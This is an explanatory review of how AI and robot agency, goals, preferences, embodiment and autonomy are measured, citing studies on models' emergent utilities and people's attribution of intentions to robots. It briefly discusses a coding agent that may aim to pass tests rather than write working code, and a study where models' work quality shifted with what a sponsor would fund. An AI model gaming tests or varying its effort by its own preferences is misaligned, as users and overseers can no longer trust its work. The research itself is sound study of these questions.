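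An agent's choices are even harder to predict if the observer doesn't know its goal. A coding agent rewarded in training for passing tests, for instance, might be trying either to pass tests or to write working code. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can still narrow down an agent's choices if she knows how closely its real goal follows the one she can measure. If she can assume nothing about that link, she can't infer from past behaviour what the agent will prefer in new circumstances. These limits add to those created by the observer's own choices, such as where she decides the system ends.

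The main objection is that the proofs consider the worst case, treating every causal model that fits the data as possible, however contrived. A doctor would reject many of those models because she knows some physiology. Bellot and colleagues accept that even partial knowledge of how the causes are connected narrows the range, as does observing the agent in more kinds of surroundings. Real agents may also be harder to predict than the ideal ones in the proofs, because they don't always choose what they expect to work best. The results are therefore a reason to test an agent in the conditions where people will use it and to examine its internal workings, but not to dismiss behavioural evidence.

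### Do a model's preferences fit together?

The block and grid tests gave each model a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models have preferences that nobody deliberately gave them. They had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders because a model may favor the option listed first.

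They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

*P* = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If utilities like these predict choices that weren't used to calculate them, the model's preferences are fairly consistent.

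Larger models had more consistent preferences. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices produced one in fewer than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

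Later tests found less consistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. These inconsistencies remained even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. Chawla and colleagues argue that a model may combine several rankings that are each consistent but together produce inconsistent choices, just as majority votes can be inconsistent when each voter's opinions are consistent.

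This doesn't refute the finding about the largest models, because the models in this study were fairly small. The study's statistical test also assumes that every option has the same amount of random variation, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let it differ between outcomes. Several models also seemed to have more than one ranking of cities by population. Because a city's population is a matter of fact, multiple rankings may sometimes reflect different kinds of error rather than different values.

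Choices between money now and more money later raise a similar doubt. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices followed a smooth curve, but their main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models' choices were unstable.

The main objection is that even consistent preferences may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman first confirmed that their seven models had consistent preferences, with fitted utilities predicting about 94% of new choices. They then told each model that if its essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country or adopting a policy. The model ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low.

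If the preferences worked as goals, the models should have produced better work for the outcomes they ranked highly, but the judges preferred that work only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The appeals to perform well had shown that the models could do better. What the sponsor would pay for also affected their work, which tended to be worse when the money would go to something harmful.

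Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences may therefore affect what a model recommends or refuses more than how hard it works.

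## When do people treat a machine as having intentions?

The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may say that it "wants" to get back to its charger. Psychologists study when people talk and think about machines this way, but their results describe the people rather than the machines. A high score in these studies means that people found it natural to explain a machine's behavior by beliefs and desires, as they also do with cartoon characters.

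The results still matter to anyone who agrees with Dennett that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behavior. These studies show which machines people treat this way, but they rarely show whether doing so predicts the machines' behavior.

### Choosing between two explanations

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) presents the InStance questionnaire, which is based on the humanoid robot iCub. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of iCub doing something, such as grasping or pointing at an object, above a slider with a sentence at each end. One sentence explains the behaviour mechanically, for instance by calibration, and the other mentally, for instance by curiosity. Participants move the slider from the middle towards the sentence they find more plausible, which gives a score from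 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

The average for 106 Italian speakers was 40.73. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 14.6 between participants, so the average was about 0.64 standard deviations below the midpoint of 50. People leaned towards mechanical explanations clearly but not overwhelmingly. Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that the average is significantly above 0, but this is less informative than the comparison with the midpoint. Anyone who ever stops short of the mechanical end scores above 0, so the test was almost certain to give that result.

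The averages for individual scenarios ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Participants also disagreed about the same pictures. In 32 of the 34 scenarios, the standard deviation was between 30 and 42 points, partly because many participants pushed the slider close to one end or the other. Of the 89 participants unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above.

Showing the robot with a person may raise scores. Eight of the nine scenarios that averaged above 50 showed iCub with one person. Scenarios with one person averaged about 54, and those with no people averaged about 35. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary scenarios, but they tested whether answers to the social scenarios rose and fell together across participants, not whether their averages were higher. The scenarios also differed in other ways, and the only two with two people averaged 29, so the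 person may not be the cause.

Nobody knows what a human would score on this scale. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human actor, but participants found it strange because "calibration" is an odd explanation for a person's behavior. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental) without knowing that they described a robot. The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones still averaged 4.3, so the researchers rewrote 15 pairs.

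Answers to the items are consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is usually between 0 and 1, was 0.83), so the items measure something in common, which could be a habit of speech. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, report a reliable structure for a revised version, but it still contrasts mental with mechanical descriptions, so someone who thinks both descriptions of iCub are true has no good place to put the slider.

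### Agency and experience

Researchers can also use questionnaires to find out which mental capacities people see in a machine. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and the robot Kismet. In some surveys, respondents compared every pair of characters on one capacity, such as feeling pain. In others, they made personal judgments, such as which character they liked more.

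Gray and colleagues found that two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in the average ratings of 18 capacities. "Experience" covers 11 of them, including hunger, fear, pain, desire and joy. "Agency" covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Agency in this sense involves much more than sensing and acting, so a thermostat could be an agent under that simpler definition and still score at the bottom of this dimension.

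*Robots with Display Screens* summarizes Kismet's ratings as moderate for agency and very low for experience. Respondents rated Kismet by comparing it with other characters, so the moderate score shows only where it ranked among them, not whether respondents thought it could plan. They also read a description in which Kismet "perceives" social signals and replies with gaze, facial expression and babbling, which may have raised its agency score.

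People's willingness to punish a character for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with the agency they saw in it and at only 0.22 with the experience they saw in it. Their reluctance to harm the character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. If people see a driverless taxi much as they saw Kismet, they may be more willing to blame it than to avoid harming it.

It is less clear that there are exactly two dimensions. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%. The analysis used averages for only 13 characters, one of them a robot. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* asked about nearly all the same capacities for a single robot, and its first experiment produced three factors, the third being emotion understanding and morality. The paper got two factors only by setting the analysis to produce two.

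Intention is not among the 18 capacities. Planning belongs mostly to agency, while desire belongs to both dimensions, but more to experience. Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, describe a rival scheme by Weisman, Dweck and Markman with three factors: body, heart and mind. It groups intentions with hunger and pain under "body". The choice of scheme therefore partly determines whether a robot that seems to plan but not to feel counts as having intentions.

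### What raises or lowers attribution

*Mental State Attribution to Robots*, a review of 155 studies by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), found that people's tendency to attribute mental states to robots depends on their age and motivation and on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. Movement alone can be enough to make people see intentions. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1940s film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle. All but one of the viewers described the shapes as living beings. In a later study, changing the speed and path of an automatic door led people to attribute intent to it.

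Pohl and colleagues tested five kinds of behaviour in robots that don't look human, one in each experiment. The table adds an illustration for each.

| Cue | Meaning | How a robot vacuum might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Its actions affect other things | It bumps a ball, which rolls away |
| Equifinality | It reaches one goal by different means | It goes round the sofa when a chair blocks its usual way to the charger |
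| Efficiency | It takes no needless steps | It heads straight for the charger |
| Learning sensitivity | It uses past experience | It avoids the rug that jammed it yesterday |
| Context sensitivity | It adjusts to its surroundings | It slows down near a toddler |

Participants watched five short videos of a robot that showed a given cue and five of a robot that didn't, then rated both. Each of the five cues raised the ratings. A single cue also tended to raise ratings of characteristics that the robot hadn't shown, which Pohl and colleagues compare to a halo effect. An owner who sees her vacuum take a direct route may therefore assume that it also learns. The videos alternated between the two robots, which made the difference easy to notice, so the effect may be weaker when someone sees only one robot.

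A robot's appearance and behaviour seem to affect different judgements about its mind. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* cites one study in which humanlike robots scored higher on perceived experience than mechanical-looking ones, and another in which a robot's behaviour affected its perceived agency. The paper's own experiment used a moving gelatin object that people were asked to eat. People also explain robots' actions in terms of mental states when the robots seem autonomous. Only the appearance of autonomy can matter here, since a robot with a hidden human operator would look just as independent.

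People's prior beliefs about a robot also matter. *I See What You Mean*, a study of how people's attention follows another agent's gaze, concludes that what matters is whether they believe the agent has mental states, not whether it does. *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* reports that repetitive behaviour by the robot iCub affected both how intentional it seemed and how people's attention followed its gaze. Gaze experiments usually repeat the same head movement many times, so the procedure may alter the attitude it is supposed to measure.

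### Robots, screens and chatbots

In their review, Thellman and colleagues found that people tend to attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. The pattern seems to depend on how socially the machine behaves. Computers and robots usually also differ in looks, movement and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having a body. A cleaner test would compare a robot with an on-screen face that runs the same program and uses the same words and gaze.

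People can treat software socially even when it has no body. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which people evaluated a computer more kindly when they typed their answers into that computer than when they used another one or wrote on paper, though presumably few of them thought the computer would be hurt.

People may rate human and robot behaviour as similarly intentional but process it differently. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes an earlier study in which participants watched a human and a robot on a screen and gave the two broadly similar ratings for how intentional their behaviour was. But in the six experiments of *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction*, people worked out what a human was looking at or about to do faster than they did for a robot.

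According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey by Colombatto and Fleming found in 2024 that most of a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience and other mental states to ChatGPT. The more often people used it, the more they attributed to it. Frequent use could make a chatbot seem more like a person, but people who already see it that way may also choose to use it more.

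This result fits poorly with the usual picture, which *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarises as machines having some agency but no experience. The wording may explain part of the gap, since a respondent can attribute "some degree" of experience to a chatbot without thinking that it feels much. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, likewise concerns experience. Answers about experience are a poor guide to beliefs about intention, because someone could deny that a coding agent feels anything and still think that it intends to fix a bug.

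### A manner of speaking

Calling a robot "curious" may just be a convenient way to talk. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that people can ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot without thinking those states really exist. Marchesi and colleagues likewise caution that InStance participants may only be treating iCub as if it had a mind.

Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked 66 Swedish speakers directly which position was closest to their own, both for today's robots and for robots in principle, including future ones.

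| Position on robots' thoughts and intentions | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They have them, or can have them | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| Don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| They lack them, or can't have them | 71.2% | 51.5% |

Most participants kept their position on robots in principle after answering 15 questions about the nature of thinking. This pilot study used a convenience sample, and even with a random sample of 66, the 71.2% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The wording of the options was also slightly uneven, at least in English translation. For today's robots, the negative option said that they lack "genuine" thoughts and intentions, while the positive one left out "genuine", so a participant who thought that robots have simple, artificial intentions could have agreed with both. The options about robots in principle didn't include the word,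 which may explain some of the difference between the columns.

Comparing the 71.2% with the American survey does not show that people see more of a mind in ChatGPT than in robots, because the studies differed in the country, sample, machine and mental state they covered. One also counted people who attributed any degree of experience, while participants in the other had to choose a position.

Behaviour and brain activity avoid some problems of wording but bring others. Thellman and colleagues' review found that self-reports sometimes conflict with behavioural and neurological evidence. Each kind of evidence has an explanation that doesn't involve a mind:

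- **Gaze:** people's attention follows a robot's gaze, but *Can the robot "see" what I see?* notes that it also follows arrows.
- **Brain responses:** a smiling robot can evoke early brain responses similar to those for a smiling person, as Pohl and colleagues report. These may show only that the brain has detected a face.
- **Pupils:** pupil dilation predicted how sensitive people were to humanlike hints in a robot's behaviour in *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, but it is a sign of mental effort, which mechanical puzzles also require.
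- **Choices:** *Too good to be true* reports that people refuse free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. They could be suspicious of whoever sent the robot.

The measures sometimes agree. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* reports an example from a study of the robot iCub. Vicarious sense of agency is the feeling of control that people can have over someone else's action. Such agreement is better evidence than any single score, but it still concerns how people respond to the robot.

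Researchers don't yet share a standard instrument for measuring whether people treat a machine as having intentions. Galvez and Hanono (2024) examined 501 papers in search of valid and reliable questionnaires about the minds of humanoid robots and kept only 11. *A scoping review of HRI research on anthropomorphism* (2023) covered 57 studies of human-robot interaction and found seven definitions of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to things that aren't human. According to the expert reviewers of the HRI Scale Database (2025), even the widely used capacities from Gray and colleagues lack formal item-by-item validation.

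None of these measures tests whether interpreting a machine as having intentions succeeds, so they are incomplete for anyone who defines intentionality by successful interpretation. InStance participants judge which explanation of a finished event sounds more plausible, and nobody checks their judgments against what iCub does next. An experimenter could instead tell one group that a vacuum "wants to recharge", give another group the rule that sends it to the charger, and see which group better predicts what it does when someone shuts the door.

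## Do the same criteria work for robots and for software?

Most measures of autonomy and goal-directedness began with one kind of machine. Engineers wrote the driving levels for cars, for instance, and the figures on working time come from a program that edits files. A standard for both robots and software would have to account for any difference a body makes, and researchers don't even agree on what counts as having a body.

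### Six notions of embodiment

*What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) compares six notions of embodiment from the literature. The table's last two columns apply them to two of the recurring examples.

| Notion | What it requires | Robot vacuum | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | The system and its surroundings affect each other | Yes | Yes |
| Historical | Past dealings with the surroundings shaped the system | Only as far as it learns | Arguably, through training |
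| Physical | A physical body | Yes | No |
| Organismoid | A body like a living thing's in form or senses | Hardly | No |
| Organismic | A living body | No | No |
| Social | Postures, gestures or expressions that matter in dealing with others | Open question | Open question |

The physical notion of embodiment excludes software but little else, since chairs and tables have bodies too. The organismoid notion requires a body that resembles an organism's, but the resemblance may be limited to one important detail. Ziemke's example is a small wheeled robot that researchers used as a model of a cricket. It looked nothing like a cricket, but its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the processing it needed to respond to particular sound frequencies.

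On the historical notion, a program can count as embodied. In *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, Riegler (2002) counts a system as embodied if it has gained competence in the environment in which it developed. According to Ziemke, Riegler allows this for programs that result from self-organisation rather than explicit design. A coding agent that learned by trial and error in real software projects would seem to qualify, but a thermostat wouldn't, because its manufacturer fixed its rule in advance.

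The six notions don't form a scale, because the thermostat has a body but not the history, and the coding agent may have only the history.

### Coupling as a matter of degree

Measuring degrees of embodiment requires a quantity that can vary. In *On Bots and Bacteria*, Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues define a system as embodied in an environment if some states of each can disturb the other. This definition works for any environment, including a file system. It also counts a granite outcrop in the Antarctic as embodied, because the outcrop and the wind disturb each other. Quick and colleagues give this example themselves, and Riegler objects that every system is coupled to its surroundings in some way.

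Dautenhahn, Ogden and Quick (2003), in *From Embodied to Socially Embedded Agents*, treat embodiment as a matter of degree. The more a system and its surroundings can disturb each other, the more embodied the system is. A rock still counts as embodied under this definition, but it can be less embodied than a cat.

One way to measure embodiment is to count the information that passes in each direction between an agent and its environment. Suppose a thermostat distinguishes 64 temperatures and can turn the heating on or off. Each reading carries at most 6 bits and each decision at most 1, for a total of 7. Now suppose a coding agent reads a 3,000-character test report and writes a 300-character command. If each character carries about one bit, the total is 3,300 bits, more than 400 times the thermostat's. By this measure, the coding agent would be far more embodied than the thermostat, even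 though it has no body.

A defender of the relational view could accept that result, since the coding agent interacts with its surroundings in much richer ways. But the count has the same weakness as empowerment, because it includes information that is irrelevant to what the system is trying to do, such as the large amount of detail about clouds that a taxi's cameras take in.

### Does intelligence need a body?

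In the early 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, argued that AI research should be about mobile robots. One of his reasons was that a designer who tests a program with simulated sensors can leave out whatever is inconvenient, whereas a robot in an ordinary office has to cope with cleaners, moved furniture and drifting sensors. Even the early programs that copied block towers with a robot arm had worked only under careful lighting and with plain blocks.

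Brooks's other reason was that a program's symbols needed a connection to the world to have meaning, a view he shared with those who make the robot reply to Searle. He also thought that reasoning depended on perception and movement, which he said evolution had taken much longer to perfect.

*Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993) replied to Brooks that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research. An operating system or a database is a real environment rather than a simulated one. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes a "softbot", or software robot, that worked in UNIX. Its sensors were commands that report something, such as the names of the files in a folder, and its effectors were commands that change something, such as moving or compressing a file. A user could ask it to watch a bulletin board for posts containing the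 word "bicycle", or to compress large files at midnight if nobody had changed them for a week.

The softbot Rodney worked in a real environment that could change unexpectedly. Other users logged in and out, renamed files and deleted folders, so its stored information about them went out of date. Rodney also had to distinguish finding out whether something was true from making it true. If a user wanted to find a file called "core-dump" and delete it, a planner that ignored this distinction could rename somebody's unpublished paper "core-dump", count the search as a success and then delete the paper.

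Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, took a middle position, arguing that software without a physical body can be intelligent, but only if it is "embodied" in the sense of being an autonomous agent coupled to its environment. One of his examples, Sumpy, lived in a UNIX file system, where it compressed and backed up files and put itself to sleep when the computer was busy. A thermostat's environment, by contrast, is a single number, the temperature.

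These replies answer Brooks's point about testing fairly well, because a bad design can fail in a file system just as it can in an office. They are weaker on meaning, since a softbot that searches for the word "bicycle" has no access to bicycles. The remaining disagreement is over how much the difficulties of physical environments matter. Etzioni called them "thorny but peripheral" and liked software because it avoids them, while Brooks thought that dealing with them was most of what intelligence is.

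Brooks treated the question as empirical, and the evidence since then counts against him on software. Coding agents now complete tasks that take an expert a working week, and they do it without a body. Folding a shirt has proved harder to automate than people would expect from how they rank it against programming, which is closer to what Brooks expected.

### Which measures carry over

The policy notation works for both robots and software agents. But *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* notes that a robot has cameras for sensing and other parts for acting, while a software agent uses communication channels for both. When the coding agent runs the tests, for example, it learns the results and may also change files. An analyst who calculates empowerment or draws a system's boundary must therefore decide which part of each command counts as sensing.

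Some tests are easier with software. To find out whether a coding agent intends a result, an experimenter can copy the project, guarantee the result in one copy and run the same agent in both. Replaying the same street scene with and without a pedestrian is possible only in a simulator. Repeating a test is also much easier with software. If an attempt takes five minutes, a robot that folds shirts needs more than 83 hours for 1,000 attempts, and somebody has to put a crumpled shirt back each time. A thousand copies of a coding agent, running in parallel, could finish in five minutes.

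**Operating conditions** are harder to carry over from robots to software. A company that runs driverless taxis can list the streets, speeds and weather in which they may drive. A coding agent may encounter any program anyone has written, and web pages that change overnight. A developer can create a list by confining the agent to a sealed computer with fixed tools, but this makes the agent less useful. A robot that is supposed to tidy any kitchen has the same problem, so the cause is generality rather than the lack of a body.

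**Working time** is a more consistent measure for robots than for software. A faster chip doesn't let a self-driving taxi cross a city in half the time, so an hour of unsupervised driving represents a fairly stable amount of work. The amount a coding agent does in an hour is less stable, as the usage study showed, so the time a person would need for the same task is a better unit for software.

**Approval** works only when the machine can wait for it. The coding agent can sit at a prompt all weekend without harm. A taxi travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can't, because stopping has consequences of its own, and nobody could approve each of the dozens of commands a robot arm may receive every second. Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, where the machine acts only if a human approves, therefore suits each step of a coding agent's work, but for a robot it makes sense only for whole tasks,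 such as "clear the table".

Agents are easy to count when each has a body, but Etzioni and colleagues pointed out that a softbot can log in to another machine, copy itself and start the copy running. Suppose a coding agent divides a job among ten copies that work in parallel for an hour, and the user corrects one of them once. That is one intervention per hour of the job, but one per ten hours of the copies' combined working time. Both figures are correct, so a developer can report the lower rate to make the agent look more autonomous.

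Because each self-driving taxi has a body, we can tell how many vehicles there are, where each one is, and which one a police officer has to stop. Some questions about boundaries remain open even for robots. Thousands of taxis may run the same software, so one fault can affect them all at once, and a remote helper may count as part of the system for some purposes but not for others.

### Profiles in place of a score

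Because one number hides these differences, some researchers give each system a profile. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, long-term planning and intentionality. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world directly, without a person to carry out the system's suggestions. By "intentionality" Dung means acting for reasons, which is closer to having an intention than to the way a belief is about something.

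Lassiter and Bent also use five dimensions, but only autonomy and goal-directed behaviour are the same as Dung's. The other three are interaction with the environment, learning, and "temporal coherence", which is consistency of memory, context and intent over time. A system that forgets its task halfway through would score lower on temporal coherence, which Dung's profile does not measure separately.

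Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat autonomy as one part of a profile, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their efficacy scale combines how much control a system has with whether its environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A program that plays a computer game has simulated effects and a driverless taxi has physical ones. A coding agent's effects are mediated, because it affects the physical world through other machines and people. The kind of environment is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do, since a faulty update to a hospital's software can do far more harm than a robot vacuum bumping into a chair.

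The next table uses Dung's dimensions and adds a fifth machine, a pair of espresso-making robot arms from the company Physical Intelligence. The arms run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. "Measured" means someone has published a figure, "estimated" means a rating by inspection or a calculation from a definition, and "undefined" means the answer depends on a choice nobody has settled.

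| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Up to 1 bit per decision (estimated) | Years without help (estimated) | Physical, one room (estimated) | None (estimated) | Undefined |
| Robot vacuum | High for covering the floor (estimated) | Days, until it gets stuck (estimated) | Physical, one floor (estimated) | One cleaning run (estimated) | Undefined |
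| Driverless taxi | High for reaching the address (estimated) | 13,000 miles per disengagement in Waymo's 2019 tests (measured) | Physical, a car in traffic (estimated) | One trip (estimated) | Undefined |
| Espresso robot | High for making the drink (estimated) | 13 hours in one run (measured by the developer) | Physical, within arm's reach (estimated) | One drink (estimated) | Undefined |
| Coding agent | Mostly less than full use of ability, in older models stacking imaginary blocks (measured) | Median turn of 45 seconds, with one in a thousand over 40 minutes (measured) | Mediated, with a reach that is undefined until someone lists its permissions | About 30% of planning decisions (measured) | Undefined, though GPT-4 passed some single tests |

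Three of the five measured cells are for autonomy, the dimension companies have the most reason to record. The intentionality column is undefined because the available tests use different criteria for what counts as intentionality, even for the thermostat.

The order of the machines reverses between columns. The thermostat ranks first for time without help and the coding agent last. The taxi ranks well above the espresso robot, since its 13,000 miles would take over 500 hours at an average of 25 miles an hour. The coding agent probably ranks first for planning, with the thermostat last. If a rater puts physical effects above mediated ones, the coding agent ranks last again, below the thermostat, which controls a single switch.

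Changing the unit can reverse the order within one column. The espresso robot ranks higher by running time, since it ran for 13 hours and the coding agent rarely works for one. The coding agent could rank higher by the amount of human work done, since it might finish several days' worth in a single long turn, while 13 hours of making coffee is at most 13 hours of a barista's work. Anyone who adds up the columns to get a total has to decide how to weigh an hour of making coffee against a repaired program, and the profile gives no basis for that decision.

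### What robot developers report

Physical Intelligence announced the model behind the espresso robot, π*0.6, in November 2025. The model learned partly from its own attempts and partly from corrections by a person who took over the arms remotely when something went wrong. Besides the 13 hours of making coffee, the company reported that the robot folded unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours in a home that was new to it. On some of the model's hardest tasks, the new training method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

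A long run is good evidence of endurance, but the developer chooses which run to publish, and someone presumably refilled the robot's beans during it. Success rates depend on what counts as one attempt. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Trials are also often small, and 19 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 75% and almost 100%.

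The American company Figure reported in 2025 on a trial of its humanoid robots at a BMW factory. It gave a target of zero human interventions per shift, but a target doesn't show how often the robots met it. In January 2026, Figure said that a humanoid run by its Helix 02 model had emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in about four minutes without human help. The demonstration is impressive, but one successful run isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

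Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, makes such claims harder to interpret. Developers use it to record training examples, which is compatible with full operational autonomy later. They also use it to rescue a robot in trouble, which should count as an intervention. Some sell it as part of the product. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, the company said that a remote employee could guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot before the launch and reported that a person controlled it during every chore she saw. The same robot may therefore load a dishwasher by itself one day and under remote control the next, and its owner might not see any difference.

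There are few independent evaluations of robot models. The most systematic is probably RoboArena, a project that began in 2025 with evaluators at seven academic institutions. They use the same type of robot arm but choose their own tasks and rooms, so a developer can't tune a model to a known test. Each evaluator runs two models on the same task without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The first round covered seven models and more than 600 comparisons.

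RoboArena ranks models against each other, which doesn't show whether any of them is fit to be left alone in a kitchen. It also covers only models that developers make available and that can run on its standard arm, which leaves out most commercial humanoids. Robots in homes and factories seem to have no equivalent of California's disengagement reports. If a robot maker published how many hours its robots ran and how many times people took over remotely or reset the scene, buyers would learn more than they can from a video.
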